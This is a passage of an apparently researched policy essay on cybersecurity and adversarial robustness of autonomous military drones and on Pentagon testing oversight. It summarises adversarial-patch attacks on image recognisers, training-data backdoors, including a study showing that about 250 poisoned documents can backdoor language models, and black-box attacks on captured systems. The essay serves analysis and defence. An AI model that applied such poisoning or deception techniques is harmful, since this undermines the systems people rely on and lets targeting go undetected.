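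The ministry said its tests aim to catch vulnerabilities "early". No harm had yet occurred, but the boats had been in service since March and the Gulf preparations were already under way. The Telegraph's source had "lost confidence in the platform", but the navy evidently still trusted it. *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 3 December that the navy had launched a K3 from a warship and recovered it for the first time.

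### Markings that fool a recogniser

The attacks described so far could all be used against a drone with a human pilot. If a weapon recognises targets by itself, an attacker can also deceive it through its camera, without hacking into it.

Suppose a highly simplified recogniser calculates its score for "armoured vehicle" by multiplying the brightness of each of n pixels by a weight and adding the results. If the typical weight has size m, and an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about εmn. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of it cancels and the score moves by only about εm√n. With a million pixels, the deliberate change moves the score about 1,000 times as far as the noise does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a similar explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing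 Adversarial Examples* (2015). Real models are more complicated, but this is why a recogniser can perform well in rain and dust and still fail against a pattern designed to fool it.

To fool a drone's image recognition, an enemy has to put a misleading pattern on the targeted vehicle, because it can't edit the images inside the drone's computer. The pattern must work from many angles and distances. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their model misread it as the speed limit sign they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames taken from a moving car. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch for a person to hold. When they added it to test photographs, a common detector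 found only about 26 percent of the people it had found without the patch.

Military researchers quickly saw the use of this. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, edited overhead photographs to add patches to large aircraft. Such aircraft are too big for an ordinary camouflage net, but a patch covering a small part of one could stop a detector from finding it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put real patches on or beside cars and photographed them from above. The patches made the detector significantly worse at finding the cars.

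### How much of this would work in a war

The laboratory figures probably exaggerate the danger. In most of these experiments the attackers had a copy of the model and could adjust their pattern until it worked. Printing and weather also weaken the effect. Shack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured how size, rotation, brightness and colour affected a patch's performance in the real world, and tried to reproduce the same conditions digitally. The patch's performance still differed by up to 64 percent between the real and digital tests.

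A patch may also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide if the other side knows to look for patches. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, designed 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses from a detector trained on drone pictures. Many of them worked, but a detector that looked for the patches found them 24 percent more easily, on average, than the original detector had found the vehicles.

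Commercial products can be harder to attack than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested. One likely reason, which also applies to drones, is that many cars remember a sign after detecting it once, so an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame as the car approaches.

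The rule that a drone uses to combine frames therefore matters as much as the fooling rate. Suppose a marking hides a vehicle in 85 percent of frames, much like the stickers on the stop sign, and the drone examines 30 frames as it approaches. If one detection is enough to trigger an attack, and the frames are independent, the vehicle escapes less than 1 percent of the time. If the software requires five detections in a row, to avoid attacking a tractor by mistake, the vehicle escapes about 99.8 percent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a precaution that protects civilians can still make a weapon much easier to deceive.

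Crude tricks may be a bigger problem than patterns designed to fool a model. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a trial in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days teaching a sensor system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected from 300 metres away. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. They had no copy of the model and did no mathematics, but guessed correctly that it had not been trained to detect people who moved or disguised themselves in these ways.

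The cardboard box trick is one anecdote about an experimental system, and engineers could presumably have added cardboard boxes to the training images within a week. The trick works only until the other side notices it and retrains the system.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training data may not need to deceive the model later. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model that recognised American road signs normally but identified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular small sticker on it. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests won't reveal it, because testers don't know which sticker to try.

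They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. Part of the backdoor survived, and the sticker reduced the new model's accuracy by 25 percent on average. A developer who retrains a freely available image model on pictures of tanks does much the same thing, and may inherit any backdoor the original author put there.

An attacker may need only a small amount of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and language models are not systems that recognise targets, but the result weakens the idea that a huge training set dilutes the effect of a few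 bad examples.

Combat footage is hard to trust as training data because the enemy appears in it and can choose what to show. An army that retrains its drones on new footage every month gives its opponent a monthly chance to influence them. Doing so would take patience, and human labellers might notice. There is no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a fielded weapon's training data, but a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary missed target, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

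### Why captured drones matter

An enemy that captures a drone can test paint patterns on it without extracting the model in readable form. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) only fed pictures to models that companies ran online and recorded the answers. They used the answers to train a substitute model, designed pictures to deceive it, and then tried those pictures on the original models. Amazon's model misclassified 96 percent of them and Google's 89 percent. Those models only had to read handwritten digits, so patterns painted on a vehicle would probably fool a drone less often, but an enemy could query a working drone on a laboratory bench in the same way.

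Whatever brought down the RQ-170, Iran gained a great deal from having it and went on to produce drones of the same shape. Israel shot one down in its own airspace in February 2018 and said the design drew heavily on the American original. Copying the airframe took years, but an attacker who can get past the encryption can copy a file much faster.

### When no operator is watching

Autonomy removes some of these attacks and makes others more rewarding.

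| Part | With a human pilot | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Jamming usually ends the attack | Jamming may stop only the video, or an order to abort |
| Satellite navigation | The pilot may notice the wrong landscape | The software has to notice, and the permitted area may shift |
| Software update | Can change how the drone flies | Can also change the target list or the model |
| Camera | A person judges the picture | Markings, decoys and bad training data can decide the attack |
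| Capture | Gives away radio equipment and parts | Also gives away the model and its rules |

People and models make different mistakes. Human pilots are not hard to fool, and inflatable tanks have worked on people since the Second World War. But an odd checkerboard on a tank's roof that might fool a model would not stop a pilot from recognizing the tank. When a person and a model both check a target, the enemy has to deceive both at once.

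Some drones already limit what their operators see. Quantum's Twister, a four-kilogram reconnaissance drone that the Bundeswehr has ordered, classifies targets with an onboard computer and sends its operators only the relevant information, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Quantum Systems wins Bundeswehr contract to supply Twister drones*. This saves radio time and attention, but if a marking makes the model ignore a vehicle, the operators may never receive the image in which they would have spotted it.

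A model's confidence is a poor substitute for a second observer. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile from one angle. When testers gave it pictures from a different angle, without trying to deceive it, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence scores indicated 90 percent.

The balance also depends on the enemy. A jammer works on drones its operator has never seen, but it has to be switched on near the target whenever a drone might come, and its signal reveals its position. Developing a deceptive marking takes research and probably a captured drone, but an army can then add it to every vehicle for only the cost of paint. Autonomy should therefore help most against a poorly equipped enemy and least against one with good laboratories, the kind the Pentagon says it is racing.

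Deception is hard to detect afterwards. Jamming blanks a pilot's screen, and the pilot reports it. But if 100 autonomous drones search a valley and only three attack anything, the valley may have been nearly empty, or it may have been full of vehicles with roof patterns that kept the drones from recognizing them. The drones' reports would look the same in both cases.

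## Whether military testing keeps up with fielding

Before a war, skilled testers can try to deceive or hijack a drone to find out whether an enemy could. Most of what outsiders know about such tests comes from the United States, where Congress has its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and requires the Pentagon's test office to report every year.

Other countries reveal very little. The British navy's discovery about its drone boats' cameras became public when an unnamed source told a newspaper. Ukraine can approve a drone in two weeks, but there is no public count of the flaws that get through. China and Russia are not known to publish anything comparable. American weapons may therefore look worse than weapons without public audits, but that is no reason to think those weapons are safer.

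### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was GAO's first report on the security of weapons still in development. GAO's auditors read the results of cyber tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on selected aircraft, ships, communications systems and other weapons, and interviewed officials from nine large programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational tests in those years had mission-critical flaws, which could stop a weapon from doing its job.

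The testers mostly used simple methods. In one case, two testers got into a weapon's computers within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online.

Operators often failed to notice the test teams' activity. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. A third set off the intrusion alarm, but the alarm was always red, so nobody paid attention.

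Some programmes had also left known flaws unfixed. Engineers on one weapon had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and a team used others from that test to take control of the weapon. Officials said they had a solution and blamed the contractor for not applying it. Other weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access.

Many officials nevertheless believed that their weapons were secure, including some whose programmes had never had a cyber test. They pointed to the security controls they had installed. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that these advantages make up for testers having far less time and money than an enemy.

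The testers' reply is convincing because most tests lasted only a few days or weeks, and one team had 41 hours. A weapon that passes such a short test may still have flaws that an enemy with more time will find. Suppose a team needs 500 hours on average to find a certain flaw, and is equally likely to find it in each hour of searching. A 41-hour test would find it about 8 percent of the time, while an enemy team that searched for 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would find it 98 percent of the time.

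The tests were narrow as well as short. Testers mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate skill and did not look for counterfeit parts. In one case they could not test the contractor's network, although the weapon relied on it.

The test results show that weapons in development were often easy to break into, but they cannot give a value for p, the chance in the drone game that an enemy exploits a flaw. Even if testers can exploit a flaw, an enemy still has to reach the weapon, learn how it works and attack at a useful moment. GAO also warned that developers might have removed some of the flaws before fielding, and that its examples did not apply to every weapon.

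The lack of known attacks is weak evidence too. Officials told GAO that if someone hacked a weapon, the people running its programme would not receive the details, because intelligence agencies classify them too highly.

### Patches and contracts

There is no published figure for how many months security lags behind fielding across the American arsenal. The closest measure in GAO's 2018 report comes from one programme, whose officials said they were supposed to install each patch within 21 days of its release, but that fully testing one could take months. If a supplier issues a patch every month and testing takes three months, the weapon always lacks the latest three patches. Some weapons can also receive new software only at certain locations, which adds further delay.

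Skipping the tests would be unsafe, because a bad patch can make an aircraft's computer fail and bring down the aircraft. But by 2026 attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within about a day, so even the 21-day deadline would leave a weapon exposed for weeks if it used the affected software and an enemy could reach it.

Many weapons start with weak security because nobody asked the manufacturer for anything better. The Pentagon warned officials in its own guidance, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." Until about 2014 it concentrated on protecting office networks, and many weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements when their programmes began. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes and found that three had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Some programmes added vague ones later. Five programmes are too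 few to estimate how common this was.

A useful contract has to state what the weapon must do, how the government will check it, and when the government may reject the work. A drone contract might require the onboard computer to refuse any update that lacks a valid signature. A government team would try to install a forged update, and if it succeeded, the manufacturer would have to fix the drone at its own expense.

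The auditors also found progress in 2021, including more cyber tests during development. The Air Force already had guidance on writing such contracts, and the Army published its own in March 2022. The Navy revised its general policy the next month but did not cover contracts. In May 2026 it told GAO that it expected to finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, about seven and a half years after the auditors asked for it. Hegseth, by contrast, wants the newest commercial AI models in military hands within 30 days. Contract guidance attracts less interest than a new model, but no enemy action or scientific problem explains the delay in writing it.

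### The Pentagon's test office

Congress set up the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The military services run most trials themselves, but DOT&E approves their test plans for large programmes, judges the results independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It assesses whether a unit can carry out its mission with a weapon, keep the weapon working, and continue under attack, including cyberattack.

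The law requires this oversight for programmes that will cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). Those thresholds suit ships and fighters better than drones. If a drone costs $5,000, the Pentagon can buy 600,000 before it reaches the second threshold. The office may also choose to oversee smaller programmes, including those for cheap drones, if they interest Congress or matter greatly in combat.

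On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth gave a broader justification that November, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops do not have to fight without new weapons.

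Military Times reported that several unnamed sources had told its sister publication, Defense News, about another motive for the cuts. They said the office had just decided to oversee the Golden Dome missile shield, and officials worried that this would slow the project and raise its cost. One source said the office had heard that Golden Dome "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Nobody has confirmed this account on the record. But the Pentagon has not published the review behind the cuts, and it missed a deadline from Congress to report on their effects. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking for the analysis in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

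The reported size of the staff cut depends on who is counted. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Hegseth left it 30, a cut of 76 percent from the authorised number. A defence official counted 94 people, including 12 from the military, falling to 46, a cut of about half. The budget fell by almost 80 percent. Figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and Military Times show that the office then regained some posts.

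| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |

The Pentagon has not abandoned independent cyber testing, since its cyber team has almost recovered from its staff losses. The losses are heavier among the people who assess aircraft, ships and ground weapons, who would normally judge a drone as a whole.

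### More programmes for each official

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. It had overseen between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. It dropped programmes for several reasons, including finished tests, cancellations and mergers, so the fall does not mean that about 90 weapons are now going uninspected. Even with fewer programmes, the workload grew from about two per civilian post to nearly four.

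Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in areas they did not know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times reported that one of these areas was electronic warfare, which matters because jamming is the most common way to stop a drone. The office also lost access to a contractor's test data for about two months.

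These witnesses had seen colleagues lose their jobs, so they were hardly neutral, but the auditors' figures on posts and programmes support the complaint about workload. The figures do not show that the cuts have harmed anyone, and Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no case of a flawed weapon reaching troops because of them.

The staff also feared that the services could avoid operational and live-fire tests by using the middle tier of acquisition. This fast-track route lets a programme skip some of the usual steps and should take no more than five years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

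The law does not explicitly put fast-track programmes under the office's oversight. This has mattered more since January 2026, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not in law. GAO found no proof that any service had chosen the fast track to avoid a test. It suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes, which would make a service's motive for choosing the fast track less important.

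### What the test office found in 2025

DOT&E published its results for fiscal 2025 in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). A weapon is "effective" if a unit can accomplish its mission with it, "suitable" if it is reliable, safe and usable enough for service, and "survivable" if it withstands attack.

| | Weapons assessed in fiscal 2025 | Fully met the standard | Share in the previous nine years |
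|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 11 | 4 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable | 13 | 3 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 (50%) | 30% |

Survivability was therefore better than usual, which critics of the cuts might not have expected. But with only 12 weapons, six or more would pass about 12 percent of the time by chance even if the true rate were still 30 percent. Of the other six, four failed and two passed in part. Cyber weaknesses were still the main reason, eight years after GAO's first report.

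Ten of the 28 evaluations lacked enough data for a full judgement on at least one of the three standards, because they covered early fielding or early tests. Testing was adequate for 16 of the 26 weapons whose trials the office reviewed. Problems with the others included weapons that units received before any operational test, test versions that differed from the fielded ones, and networks that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. When a military fields a weapon sooner, the first result is often that nobody knows whether it is secure.

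In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one. This is weak evidence against the idea that its reviewers were a major obstacle, although a service can lose months preparing a plan that it expects to be approved.

On AI and autonomy, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) mostly describes what testers still need. In the *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter of its annual report, it asks for ranges where groups of uncrewed systems can operate safely with enough radio spectrum, and for realistic simulators that can run an autonomous system's actual hardware and software. It also wants more varied jammers, because current ranges do not reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. The office says it needs more people with software and data expertise to measure the risks of AI systems.

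The shortage of attackers affects security most directly. The office says that the Pentagon needs more trained cyber red teams, and that its testers need more expertise in attacking AI and in using it as a tool. The office benefits when Congress grants such requests, but GAO also heard in 2018 that programmes were struggling to hire people who understood both weapons and hacking. The office also plans to study how recent cuts to the testing workforce have affected its expertise.

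None of the published percentages is specific to autonomous weapons. The report has chapters on a few uncrewed aircraft, such as the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and MQ-4C surveillance drone, but none on the small attack drones the Pentagon is buying through Drone Dominance. The public therefore has much better evidence about how the Pentagon tests a radar or a fighter than about how it tests the weapons it most wants to field quickly.

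### Would more testing slow weapons down?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, suggests that much of the delay in fielding weapons has a cause other than testing, though supporters of fielding first treat tests as a source of delay. GAO reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes and found that the major ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. It attributes this partly to programmes that begin before their technology is mature, which roughly means before engineers have made a prototype work in realistic conditions.

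Even on the Pentagon's fast track, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined started with immature technology between 2018 and 2025, and some finished without producing anything that troops could use. GAO recommended, and the Pentagon agreed, that fast-track programmes should either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, so that those parts don't delay a simpler first version.

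For a drone, this would amount to the graded autonomy that Regan and Davidovic endorse, and it would also keep an unfinished targeting model out of the enemy's hands.

The evidence comes mostly from aircraft, ships and missiles that cost billions, and a $500 drone presents fewer engineering problems. The evidence is also about maturity rather than security, but the reasoning applies to both because late repairs take longer.

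In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and test in short cycles. Under the existing policies, testers can arrive so late that a serious finding forces engineers to redo finished work. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had not addressed any of them by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

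### What crash reports revealed about self-driving cars

Even a good test can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026), an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, shows how often this happened with self-driving cars. She sorted California's 2023 crashes by cause, using the crash reports that American regulators require from any company running autonomous vehicles on public roads.

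| Apparent cause | Share of crashes | Had developers anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car braked for an obstacle that probably was not there | 50% | No |
| Someone else did something unexpected | 33% | No |
| The car missed a real object | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

By her account, 83 percent of the crashes were of kinds that developers discovered only on real roads. In one, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, lost track of her once she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

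The size of the largest category, false detections, is partly a guess, because Cummings infers them from cars that braked suddenly and were hit from behind, and some of those cars may have had a good reason to brake. The percentages also don't measure how often the cars crashed per mile, so a reader can't tell from them whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. They do show that developers had a poor idea of which failures would be most common.

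This supports both sides of the argument about weapons. Developers learned about these failures by putting cars on the road, much as Hegseth wants to learn by fielding drones. But they did so in public, and the law required them to report the incidents they learned from. Cummings wants militaries to build physical test ranges, because an AI system tested only in simulation may have undetected failures that the simulator's designers did not imagine. A range is still worse than a road in one respect, because the people on it usually know what the test is for.

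Weapons programmes have no comparable public record, and Cummings writes that militaries do not readily share AI's battlefield failures. A drone's failures are also harder to count than a car's, because overlooking a target leaves no wreck. To learn from such oversights, a military would have to save the drone's video and pay people to look for targets the drone missed.

Publishing the failures would carry a risk that carmakers do not face, because an enemy could use a list of them to plan an attack. The Pentagon used this argument in 2026. On 30 July, its test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO, an American watchdog group that has archived them. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*,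 2026).

The worry is reasonable for future reports, but it hardly justifies hiding old ones that anyone may already have copied. The law also requires the office to produce an unclassified version. Without that version, voters and most outside researchers could not tell whether the share of survivable weapons was rising or falling.

Engineers can learn from failures without publishing them. Cummings points to commercial aviation, where sharing accident reports helped solve problems with new automation in the 1990s. The military could limit such sharing to engineers with security clearances. The Pentagon would first have to let its own programmes learn from each other. In 2018, officials who studied flaws across many weapons told GAO that they were not allowed to share specific flaws with other programmes. Experts said that designers sometimes built the same flaws into new weapons because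 nobody had told them about the earlier ones.

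## Whether defences can be ready before fielding

A military can secure a drone before fielding it only if the defences already exist. Engineers can do much of the work of protecting conventional software early, including the code that steers the drone and checks its orders. They can do far less in advance to protect the model that recognises targets, and some weaknesses appear only when an enemy encounters the weapon.

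### What a machine-checked proof is

Suppose a drone's radio software copies each incoming message into a 64-byte space in memory. If it copies a longer message in full, the extra bytes overwrite whatever sits next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well can take over the computer. Testers can't try every message, because there are more than 10²⁴ possible messages of just ten bytes. But if the software first checks the length, rejects anything over 64 bytes, and otherwise copies exactly what arrived, it never writes more than 64 bytes. This short argument is a proof that covers every possible message, including those nobody tested.

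A real program needs thousands of such arguments, and people make mistakes in long ones. Engineers therefore state in mathematical language exactly what the program must do, then write a proof that the code always does it. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones. Engineers call this family of techniques "formal methods".

Proving all of a system's software correct would take too much work, so it makes sense to start with the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls every other program's access to memory and devices. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put its proof at about 480,000 lines. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and improving the tools took another nine.

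The proof should add little to the cost of even a cheap drone, because it already exists and seL4 is open source. Even if a military had to pay for all 22 person-years again at $250,000 each, the cost would be about $18 per drone across the 300,000 that Senator Wicker expected the Pentagon to buy.

The seL4 kernel keeps programs apart by letting a program use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", a token that the kernel stores on its behalf. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the proofs show that no program can gain more authority than the system's design gives it, or change data it has no authority to change. An intruder who takes over the camera software should therefore be unable to interfere with the steering.

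### The HACMS trials

DARPA tested this idea on real vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It first gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it stop responding to its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

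Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including flight control and the link to the ground, in a language that rules out memory errors like the one in the radio example. They also proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The first rebuilt version could do only about 80 percent of the original's waypoint navigation.

The helicopter needed a different approach because it already had a lot of software. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work, in stages. They first ran the existing mission software inside a single partition on seL4, which added no security but made the next stage possible. They then split the software into several partitions with restricted communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the most sensitive parts, such as communications and cryptography, and left the camera software in its own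 partition because they assumed it had flaws.

| Trial | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, source code and documents | Took over the quadcopter in flight; could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
| First rebuilt quadcopter | The same, attacking by radio | Did not get in |
| Both vehicles with seL4 | The same, plus full control of the camera partition | Wrecked the camera software but could not leave its partition or disturb the flight |
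| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems; the helicopter flew its course safely |

The last trial resembles the British navy's trouble with the cameras on its drone boats, where an outside supplier's component did something the buyer had not expected. A hostile camera could do little harm on the helicopter because the design already treated the camera as untrustworthy. The researchers had also added a geofence, proved code that overrides everything else if the aircraft strays from its permitted area. Neither the camera nor the malware on the stick could get the helicopter out of that area.

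DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. This claim is not independent, because DARPA paid for the work and wants others to adopt it. The trials are still good evidence, because an enemy would seldom start with the complete source code and administrator's rights inside the aircraft.

### What the trials left out

The HACMS researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle, and they excluded jamming. A small drone over a battlefield will face jamming on most days, and the enemy will recover some of the wreckage. Formally verified software can stop an enemy from sending false orders over the radio, but the HACMS trials did not cover an enemy who can examine a captured drone.

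A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor) with a correctness proof. Testers ran random programs through CompCert and other compilers. They found bugs in CompCert, but only in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. In six years of computer time, they did not find in the proved part the kind of error they had found in every other compiler they tested.

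The largest gap in defences for autonomous weapons is the camera software. In HACMS, engineers treated the image software as expendable, and an attacker who controlled it could at worst send false data to the rest of the system. That was a nuisance on the helicopter, but on a drone that picks its own targets, false data from the camera software can determine whom the drone attacks.

### Ready in 2017, still on trial in 2026

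The armed forces have been slow to take up a defence that worked on a full-sized helicopter in 2017. HACMS researchers studied how to use it on ground robots, self-driving truck kits and satellites, but the US Air Force did not choose a first aircraft for a wider trial until June 2025. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced the choice, the MQ-9 Reaper. The project should last about 24 months and finish around ten years after the helicopter's flight. DARPA is working on similar trials with the Army, the Navy and NASA.

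Other users of seL4 are more numerous and may be further along, though none of the projects described here is a cheap strike drone. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference for the kernel's developers and users, includes talks on satellite software, a proof of concept for the Army's ground robots, and a reconnaissance robot small enough to throw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked on seL4 for ten years and built products with it. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed an initial integration of the kernel with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

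One obstacle is a shortage of experts in formal methods. A 2006 study that Fisher and colleagues cite counted fewer than 5,000 worldwide. The summit's organisers describe a second obstacle, a deadlock over certification. Regulators will not require proofs until the tools are mature, companies will not pay to develop the tools further without a market, and there is no market until regulators require proofs. A defence ministry could break the deadlock by requiring proofs in its contracts, as DARPA hoped in 2017.

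Fisher and colleagues concluded that proving existing code correct is harder than developing code and proof together, because engineers have to work out afterwards what the code was supposed to do. This is one of the better arguments for securing weapons before fielding them, since the same defence costs more once the design is finished. DARPA now offers tools for older code, and the Reaper trial is partly meant to measure what they cost.

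AI may reduce the work of writing proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on seL4's existing proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems held back from training. It proved 51.67 percent. The best earlier attempt, which used GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, proved 27.06 percent. The new model is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which suits secret code, but its small size also means that its score is little evidence of what the largest models can do.

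A mistaken proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it. But the theorems that the model failed to prove are probably the ones that take experts longest, so proving half of the theorems saves less than half of the work. Somebody also has to decide what the software should do, and the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

### Why nobody can prove that a recogniser is right

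The radio example worked because "never write more than 64 bytes" is an exact requirement. Nobody can write an equally exact one for "detect armoured vehicles and nothing else", because no known formula defines which arrangements of a million pixels show an armoured vehicle. Developers use learned models because they lack that formula, but without it they also have nothing to prove the model correct against.

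Mathematicians can sometimes prove that small changes to a picture will not change a recogniser's answer. Take again the simplified recogniser that adds up weighted pixel brightnesses. Suppose the picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the average size of a weight is 0.00001. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score can move by at most 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × ε, or 10ε. If a picture of a tank scores 0.5 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.05 per pixel can hide the tank.

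The guarantee is real, but it covers only one picture and one kind of change. It does not cover a patch on the tank's roof, which changes a few pixels by much more than 0.05, or a camouflage net, which changes most of them. Each new frame needs its own calculation. The guarantee also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so it can hold for a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank. The calculation is much harder for real recognisers, which are far more complicated than this one. The provable limits on how far the score can move also get looser as models grow, which weakens the guarantee.

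DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, aimed to develop defences against whole classes of adversarial attack. Its most useful results were tools for measuring the problem, including Armory, a testbed for running standard attacks against a proposed defence, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Developers can use these tools to compare recognisers and reject weak ones before fielding them. However, a good score covers only the attacks in the test and falls far short of guaranteeing robustness against deception.

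A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), dates from 2025 and works within that limit. It aims to build a red team that can attack the AI in military ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. The team would help with the shortage of skilled attackers that the Pentagon's test office complains about, but it would find weaknesses without fixing them.

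In February 2026 DARPA was still inviting proposals for AI with strong assurance. The new programme, CLARA, is meant to combine learned models with automated reasoning, which reaches conclusions by logical steps that people can follow and check. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA officials think systems built mainly on machine learning typically have weak assurance and lack real safeguards. The Pentagon plans to buy such systems in large numbers well before CLARA is likely to produce a replacement.

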